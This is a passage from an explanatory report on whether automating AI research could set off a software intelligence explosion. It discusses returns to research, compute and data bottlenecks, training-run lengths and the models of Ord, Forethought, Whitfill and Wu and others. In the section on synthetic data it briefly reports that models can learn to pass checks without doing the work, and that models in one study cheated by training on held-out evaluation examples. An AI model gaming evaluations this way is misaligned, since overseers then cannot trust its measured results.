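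The value of λ also affects how sharply progress accelerates, although r determines whether it accelerates at all. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.25, ten doublings would take about 45 months instead of 35.

Progress could also be very fast for a time even if r is below 1. Automation would add a great many researchers at once, and Eth and Davidson guess that this could shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two. In one of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

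### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r from past human research, before AI automates anything. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation requires r to equal the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if quality doubled every nine months while the number of researchers doubled every twelve, r would be about 1.3.

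Epoch AI has made several estimates of this kind, which Eth and Davidson collect. The most relevant is for image recognition, with a central estimate of 1.4 and a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards because these figures leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which might double r, and entirely new abilities, which might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. But all the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

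The adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are larger than the gap between 1 and most estimates of r. Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that r for software is around 1 or slightly higher and that progress has about a 50% chance of accelerating if people do nothing to slow it.

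In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% credible interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) both included values well below 1.

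Ho and Whitfill do not put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models borrowed from image recognition. The data on software quality give only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress. They also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing. Each year between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its computing budget nearly fourfold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. With about two-thirds of the weight on computing, r comes out just below 1. Including universities, whose ideas OpenAI also uses, would raise r, because their staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

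Another difficulty is that Jones designed the model for whole economies, where inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold in a few years. The model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version with such a limit, but it is harder to estimate.

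Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and see how many useful algorithms each group finds. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, or separate the gains from better data from those from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill admit that some of these tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few companies could afford. A commenter on the essay would rather study which research tasks AI still cannot do, and why. That would help answer whether full automation will happen, but not what happens afterwards, which r is meant to describe.

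### A tenfold speed-up in 18 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Eth and Davidson are among their co-authors, so this is not an independent view of the evidence. Averaging the estimates for the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency.

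A has to double about 8.5 times for the pace to become ten times faster. Nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

λ is probably the least reliable number in this calculation. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic and hope that the data determine the ratio of λ to β, r, better than they determine either one separately. But how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

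The calculation also requires r to stay constant while the software improves enormously. With Chan and colleagues' figures, A has to become about 360 times better before the pace is ten times faster, or nearly 4,000 times better if λ is 1. On the other hand, they start from today's pace. If millions of AI researchers made progress faster from the first day, each doubling would be shorter and the tenfold speedup would come sooner.

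The calculation accounts only for diminishing returns and leaves out other possible brakes, such as shortages of chips and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and the months that a training run takes. A shortage of chips alone might be decisive, since under Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption it would reduce all their estimates of r to below 1. However, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results from two models of how far research labour can replace computing power.

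### Why r may fall

Nobody expects r to stay above 1 forever. At the physical limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, further research achieves nothing and r is zero. An intelligence explosion would therefore follow an S-shaped curve, in which progress accelerates, slows down and stops.

Forethought compares this with the growth of the human population. More people produced more food and more ideas about how to produce it, so for most of history each doubling of the population took less time than the last. Growing from 200 million to 400 million took about 1,100 years, and growing from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took about 40. Growth has slowed since then, mostly because people chose to have smaller families, so an accelerating process can slow down for reasons other than a physical limit.

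It is unclear how far AI software could improve before r fell below 1, but Eth and Davidson think there is probably a lot of room. Training the first AI able to automate AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which means that much more efficient ways of learning must exist. There is also no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum possible. These are good reasons to think that the limit is far away, but they are weaker evidence about r, because ideas could become very hard to find long before the limit. Eth and Davidson also infer that an early takeoff is more likely to be explosive, since researchers would have used up fewer of the easy ideas by then.

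With a fixed stock of chips, ideas might run out faster. Until now, researchers have had far more computing power every few years, and each increase has made more algorithms worth using. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from buying more chips. If so, past data overstate r for a loop that runs on software alone.

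Even then, a fall in r would not end rapid progress immediately. Suppose r in the earlier example dropped from 1.25 to 0.8 after ten doublings. The next doubling would take less than two months, and the software would improve about another 250-fold before a doubling again took longer than the original six months.

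## What could hold the loop back: computing power, hard tasks and data

An AI company with a million automated researchers would soon have more ideas than it could test. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, which takes chips. If the company had enough chips for 100 such tests a week, most of the researchers would be waiting their turn. Chips used to run the researchers would also be unavailable for experiments. The estimates of how fast progress would accelerate when r is above 1 left out this shortage of chips.

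The shortage matters less if researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by thinking harder before each test, using smaller models, or stopping unpromising tests early. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a firm that minimises its costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% compared with the price of computing power, and the firm responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is zero, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, just as a haulage company can't move more goods by hiring extra drivers if it has no lorries for them.

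### A ceiling on the speed of research

The usual formula for combining two inputs shows why the number 1 matters so much:

speed of research = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour. Both are 1 today, so the speed is also 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. We now hold computing power fixed and add researchers.

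| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

A company with 2,000 human researchers would get roughly ten thousand times the labour from 20 million AI ones. If the elasticity is 2, research goes thousands of times faster. If it is 0.5, research goes twice as fast, and the first hundredfold increase in labour delivers nearly all of that gain. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. Even at the ceiling, discovery would soon slow down, because ideas get harder to find and the company could no longer increase its effort to compensate.

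Without more computing power, AI research could reach a maximum of between 2 and about 100 times its current speed, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper bases this range on economists' estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital in other industries. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 for this elasticity of substitution in American manufacturing, which implies a limit of about six times the current speed, however many AI researchers are added.

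Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide. The studies behind these figures cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become cleverer and faster as well. Eight AI researchers were asked to guess what would happen if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was that progress would be six times faster.

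Forethought also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up AI research even tenfold, so it rules out elasticities below about 0.77. These researchers could redesign every experiment and optimise every piece of software, whereas a washing-machine factory has little scope for either. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on intuition about the quantity in dispute. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up.

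### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more companies responded by increasing the computing power they used per employee, the easier it probably is to substitute one input for the other.

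In the baseline version, the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to computing prices. With that elasticity, there would be no ceiling, and an r above 1 would be enough for a software intelligence explosion.

The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, not just computing power, because a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research computing power by the amount it used for training, which gives the number of full-size experiments it could run. By this measure, experiments became more expensive compared with wages, because models grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies did not noticeably replace experiments with staff, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative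 value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

Better algorithms do not relieve this shortage by themselves. As Chan and colleagues point out, an improvement in efficiency helps experiments and training equally. If a company can train the same model with half the computing power, it can also run each experiment with half. But if it uses the saving to train a more capable model, each full-size experiment also needs more computing power, and the company can run no more of them than before.

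The conclusion depends almost entirely on which of the two versions is used. With an elasticity below 1, extra researchers eventually add nothing, so r no longer determines whether progress accelerates. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could cause one without automation. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

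If the elasticity is exactly 1, an explosion is still possible but harder, because r multiplied by labour's share of research must then exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill, puts that share at about one third, and multiplying by it brings all the essay's estimates of r below 1.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they got 2.30 for the baseline and −0.01 for the alternative. Using only the years from 2020, they got 1.49 and −0.77. Calculating computing prices differently lowered the baseline to 0.89. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the other baseline estimates. It is also too close to 1 to be distinguished from it with this data. In the formula above, 0.89 would put the ceiling at around 300 times today's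 speed, which would matter only late in an explosion.

The data have worse problems. The staff figures do not separate researchers from salespeople, and Whitfill and Wu had to infer many wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had almost no information about research computing power. According to a news report, OpenAI used one third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, even though it is one of the two inputs in the alternative version. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

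Cunningham and colleagues cite very different figures for 2024, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

Neither version is clearly better. The baseline uses better data because it depends less on the assumed ratio. But if raw computing power were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely.

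### Learning from small experiments

The usual reply to the alternative version, in which near-full-size experiments are the bottleneck, is that researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it would work on a large one. Forethought adds that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-full-size experiments fell. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is a strong argument against an elasticity of zero, though rapid hiring by companies could have hidden the effect of a milder shortage.

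In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power it took to develop 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the computation in the experiments that the original papers reported. Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more hardware than eight H100 chips. A quarter took negligible computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips of an older type.

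These figures leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed an idea still worked at scale. The computation needed per discovery also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10²⁴ operations, still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

Some evidence counts against relying on small experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research by a team at the University of Chicago and reports that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and confirm. If so, Barnett's count may overstate how much a company could discover with little computing power, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer.

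Whitfill and Wu's alternative version already allows for small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But researchers extrapolate from small tests now, so today's pace of progress includes that benefit. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, learning from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size, then a hundred-thousandth.

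Something like this may have been happening. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to figures in Cunningham and colleagues, so Barnett's published experiments have been shrinking relative to the models they were meant to improve. It is unclear whether AI can continue the trend without larger tests to check its predictions.

Choosing experiments better would also save computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this with eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95%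 interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

That is direct evidence that cleverer researchers can substitute for chips. However, the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The speed at which AI reached good results was improving much faster than the quality of its final results. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that gave quick feedback and were easy to check, and they limited each run to a single chip for at most 40 hours. An AI could do very well under those conditions and still fail to predict what will work in a training run on thousands of chips.

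Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve enough to multiply effective training computation by 100,000 within a year on existing hardware. Its best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, and it argues that values within that range make little difference early on. But the formula suggests a larger difference, since a thousand times the labour would make research about 32 times faster at an elasticity of 1 and about 10 times faster at 0.83.

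### Tasks that AI cannot do

All these calculations assume that an automated researcher can do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption. Tadepalli also doubts that enough mediocre researchers could match an outstanding one, and so divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do for now. AI software can then improve in two respects:

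- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing one of those tasks better also counts as efficiency.

Suppose AI's efficiency improves without limit, but it can still do only 90% of research tasks. AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, and the human researchers all move to the remaining 10%. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, research goes at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone. At Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times as fast. Even then, progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

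Now suppose capability improves and efficiency does not. AI learns to do one task after another, but the same chips still run the same number of AI workers, who have to spread themselves over more jobs. Research effort can never exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour, and that supply has stopped growing. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement, and any amount of one cannot make up for too little of the other. With human labour and chips held fixed, both of these conditions must hold:

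efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

The efficiency condition is the usual r > 1, with software quality measured by how efficiently AI runs. The capability condition is met if the ceiling set by tasks only humans can do rises fast enough. The factor (1 − σ) makes this condition easier to meet when other tasks can partly compensate for the ones AI cannot do.

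Tadepalli estimated the growth of AI efficiency and research effort from recent trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, based on the computing power AI needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, combined with estimates from training. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These figures put the efficiency returns barely above 1.

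Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli used time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that only people could still do.

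| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The simulations drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. In another 37% of draws, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

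Efficiency is a more likely obstacle than capability. It had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, and cutting the central estimate of those returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than the other inputs combined. Capability returns could fall further without preventing an explosion. Even if tasks could not replace one another at all, the central estimate would fall only to about 1.35.

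That margin assumes, questionably, that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days, although AI now completes other research tasks of that length. If a few short tasks remain difficult, time horizons could keep doubling without removing the bottleneck.

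Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments and uses computing power only to run AI workers. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative version is right, progress could therefore stall even with both conditions met. Other omissions could make the model underestimate progress. In the model, an AI that chose research directions far better than any human would only be more efficient at that task, which may understate its effect. The model also cannot describe fully automated research, because the share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it.

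### When AI runs out of things to learn from

AI development needs training data as well as researchers, chips and algorithms. Language models acquired most of their early abilities from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of such text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to write demonstrations, but an expert may struggle to demonstrate a task that AI already does better.

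In mathematics and programming, developers have largely found a way around this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof without a mathematician reading it, and automatic tests can check code in a similar way. The successful attempts become synthetic data, which is training material made by AI. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, so the model can become better than any human teacher, and the supply of training data depends mainly on computing power.

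This only works where someone can write a reliable check. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Models can also learn to pass a check without doing the work. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models in their experiments most often cheated by training on the examples set aside for measuring progress, but they found no cheating in the newest models' final submissions.

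In biology, much of the feedback has to come from living things. An AI could propose a million drugs in an afternoon, but it could not learn which ones are safe by writing more text about them. A simulation would help only if somebody had already measured enough of the biology to make it accurate. If each round of laboratory tests took three months, more laboratories would let the AI test more drugs per round, but it would still learn from only four rounds a year, whereas an AI writing code might get thousands of results in a day.

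AI research is much closer to programming, since AI agents can change some code, run it and see whether it helped. The loop might therefore accelerate while medicine and management progressed at a fairly ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and say it might eventually spread to other fields. Some critics expect little spread, arguing that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would mostly get better at its own tests, and would need practice in the outside world to become good at anything else.

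Data might also limit the loop within AI research. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most past software progress turned out to come from better data. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the data they have, which would make a data shortage less serious.

Feedback also comes faster for some AI research tasks than for others. An engineer or an AI can find out within minutes whether a change makes an existing model run faster. But a new architecture that looks promising in small tests may disappoint in a large training run. Only that run would provide conclusive data, and it needs the same scarce chips as every other experiment.

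## How long each round takes, and where it ends

A better training method does not help an AI company much until the company has trained a model with it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "generation time" for the length of one round of the loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Generation time varies enormously with the kind of improvement. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model) in seconds, while training a new model takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, could take decades.

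Fast loops cannot simply replace slow ones. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools may make some gains, but Ord expects them to run out quickly because the model using the tools stays the same.

### Infinite ability on a fixed date

Some models of AI progress reach infinity within a few years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would therefore halve every two years. Each dollar would then buy more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost even faster.

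The result depends surprisingly little on spending. If one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the community's size becomes infinite in four to five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. In the 11-year case, he expected growth of at least a hundredfold.

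The growth model used for AI software has the same feature. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, it simplifies to:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is again the quality of the software, k is a constant, and the exponent p equals 1 + λ − β. This means p is above 1 exactly when the returns to research, r, are above 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent we call p.) When p is 2, for example, each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before.

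The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that A reaches infinity in a finite time for any p above 1. If A starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year, this takes one year when p is 2, 10 years when p is 1.1, and 100 years when p is 1.01. Moravec also found an equation, dA/dt = A × (1 + log A), in which A grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

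We can predict little about a curve's next few years from whether it reaches infinity. After three years, Moravec's second equation, which never reaches infinity, has multiplied A by nearly 200 million, while the equation with p = 1.01, which does, has multiplied it by 21.

Some economists reject any model that gives infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold forever. Einstein's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which mark where it stops applying. A growth model could describe several years of an intelligence explosion well and fail before the end.

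### Why rounds prevent infinity

These equations assume that every tiny improvement speeds up the next one immediately. Real improvement comes in steps, because an AI system has to finish its work on a successor before the successor can start.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. If a round takes a year, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and about 3.3 million after five. In the continuous version, with p = 2, A reaches infinity after one year. Growth in rounds is still extremely fast, but A stays finite after any finite number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount.

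Reaching infinity by a certain date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before it. Ord proves that this happens if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- Ability grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

Even if the gains never got bigger, ability would become infinite on a fixed date if every round added one unit and took half as long as the last. But the rounds have to shorten quickly enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit. It passes ten years after about 12,000 rounds and keeps growing, so no finite gain per round, however large, could make ability infinite by a fixed date.

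Generation time and doubling time need separate measurements. A loop that doubles ability in each one-month round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-month round. If rounds have a fixed length and each brings a much larger gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero, but ability will still be finite on every date.

Ord illustrates the shrinking of rounds with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on:

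2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky used the same series in the 1990s to argue for a singularity. Hanson (1996) replied on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998) described the argument as an illustration of feedback, not a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months.

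| Months from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

The two versions are identical for nearly four years. After that, speed in the version with a minimum round length grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. If rounds could shrink to a day, they would keep getting shorter until computers were about a thousand times faster.

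Growth could also keep accelerating after the rounds reached their minimum length, if each round multiplied ability by more than the last. Ord thinks that an explosive feedback loop would, by default, grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity, because it seems very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short.

### Training runs

Training a leading model is the most obvious obstacle to very short rounds. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more, and the whole round takes longer. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) point out that companies first run experiments, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release.

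Training runs for leading language models have also been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms. On the trend up to 2025, runs would have reached that length around 2027.

By the same reasoning, runs should be shorter if progress speeds up. In a simple version of the calculation, the longest worthwhile run in years is 1 divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and chips. At the rates Epoch AI used, this gives 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would give about one month.

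Shortening training runs uses up some of the gains in software efficiency. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes six software doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer.

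This estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI research has just become fully automated and the latest run took 100 days. The table gives the length of the explosion, measured as the time until ability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
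|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With 100-day training runs, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless runs become shorter beforehand or AI improves a great deal without full retraining. The bottom row of the table uses very extreme assumptions, including a faster start. The model can reach infinity only because it treats retraining as continuous. Separate rounds would prevent that, by Ord's argument.

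Companies can improve an existing AI model without starting again, by giving it more training, better tools or better instructions, or by making it cheaper to run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than it used for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. But this additional training also takes time and experiments, especially on large new models.

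Developers could also shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. Llama 3.1 took about two months on around 16,000 chips, so a larger cluster might have trained it faster. But the chips have to exchange data as they work, and Epoch AI notes that this limits how many can usefully share a run of a given length. If developers could not divide the work well enough, retraining would slow an intelligence explosion by much more than Forethought estimates.

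Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far these methods could go. The methods could bring the minimum well below three months but still leave it far from zero. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

### From acceleration to a plateau

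If each round multiplies ability by about the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to have four phases:

1. **Human speed.** People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work, so rounds become shorter and the growth rate rises.
3. **Machine speed.** Rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
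4. **Plateau.** Ability approaches a ceiling and growth slows to a stop.

Acceleration could therefore end because the rounds had reached their minimum length, even while good ideas were still plentiful. If ideas also became harder to find, each round would bring a smaller gain, and the third phase would slow down before ability neared any ceiling.

Ord lists several things that could set the ceiling:

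- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system or win a hopelessly unbalanced game.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some other design would.
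- **Training data.** An AI might be unable to learn certain skills because nobody had recorded the necessary information.
- **The starting AI.** Its own limitations might stop the process before it reached any of the other ceilings.

Expansion into space would raise the limit on resources only slowly. Sandberg points out that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light, so exponential growth in resource use must eventually stop. Knowledge might depend less on resources, but if the number of useful facts about nature is finite, its growth would also follow an S-shaped curve, with discoveries becoming rarer as fewer remained.

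Ord's list gives good reasons to doubt the assumption, sometimes made in discussions of superintelligence, that an explosion would continue until it produced a nearly perfect reasoner. An explosion could stop far earlier, and two explosions that began with different AI systems could stop at different levels. Some of the lower limits would be temporary, since new kinds of chips could replace silicon, but developing those chips would be a much slower loop.

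### The same progress on different scales

The shape of an intelligence explosion also depends on what is measured. A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, notes that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. The post argues that there will be no intelligence explosion if designing better machines is like chess.

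But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains the same number of points every year has exponentially growing odds. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of ability, and neither shows how quickly a better machine could design its successor. The chess record is therefore weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

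The choice of scale can determine whether growth is faster than exponential. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential. On a logarithmic scale, the same ability would grow roughly as 0.05t², which is slower than exponential. Both measures stay finite on every date, so a few months of rising growth rates cannot show that ability will become infinite by some date.

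Taking logarithms does not remove an infinity, because when a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too. Other changes of scale can, such as measuring an AI by the percentage of tasks it gets right instead of the number of tasks between failures. An AI that gets 99% of tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. At 100%, the number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

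Ord argues that METR's time horizons are somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite time horizon could reliably complete tasks of the kind in METR's tests, however long they were, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

Progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating, let alone approaching infinity. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

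## Whether the loop is already accelerating

AI now does a large share of the work at the companies that develop it, so part of Good's feedback loop already exists. It is harder to tell whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Companies can count lines of code and hours of AI use, but nobody has a direct measure of how fast research is going.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

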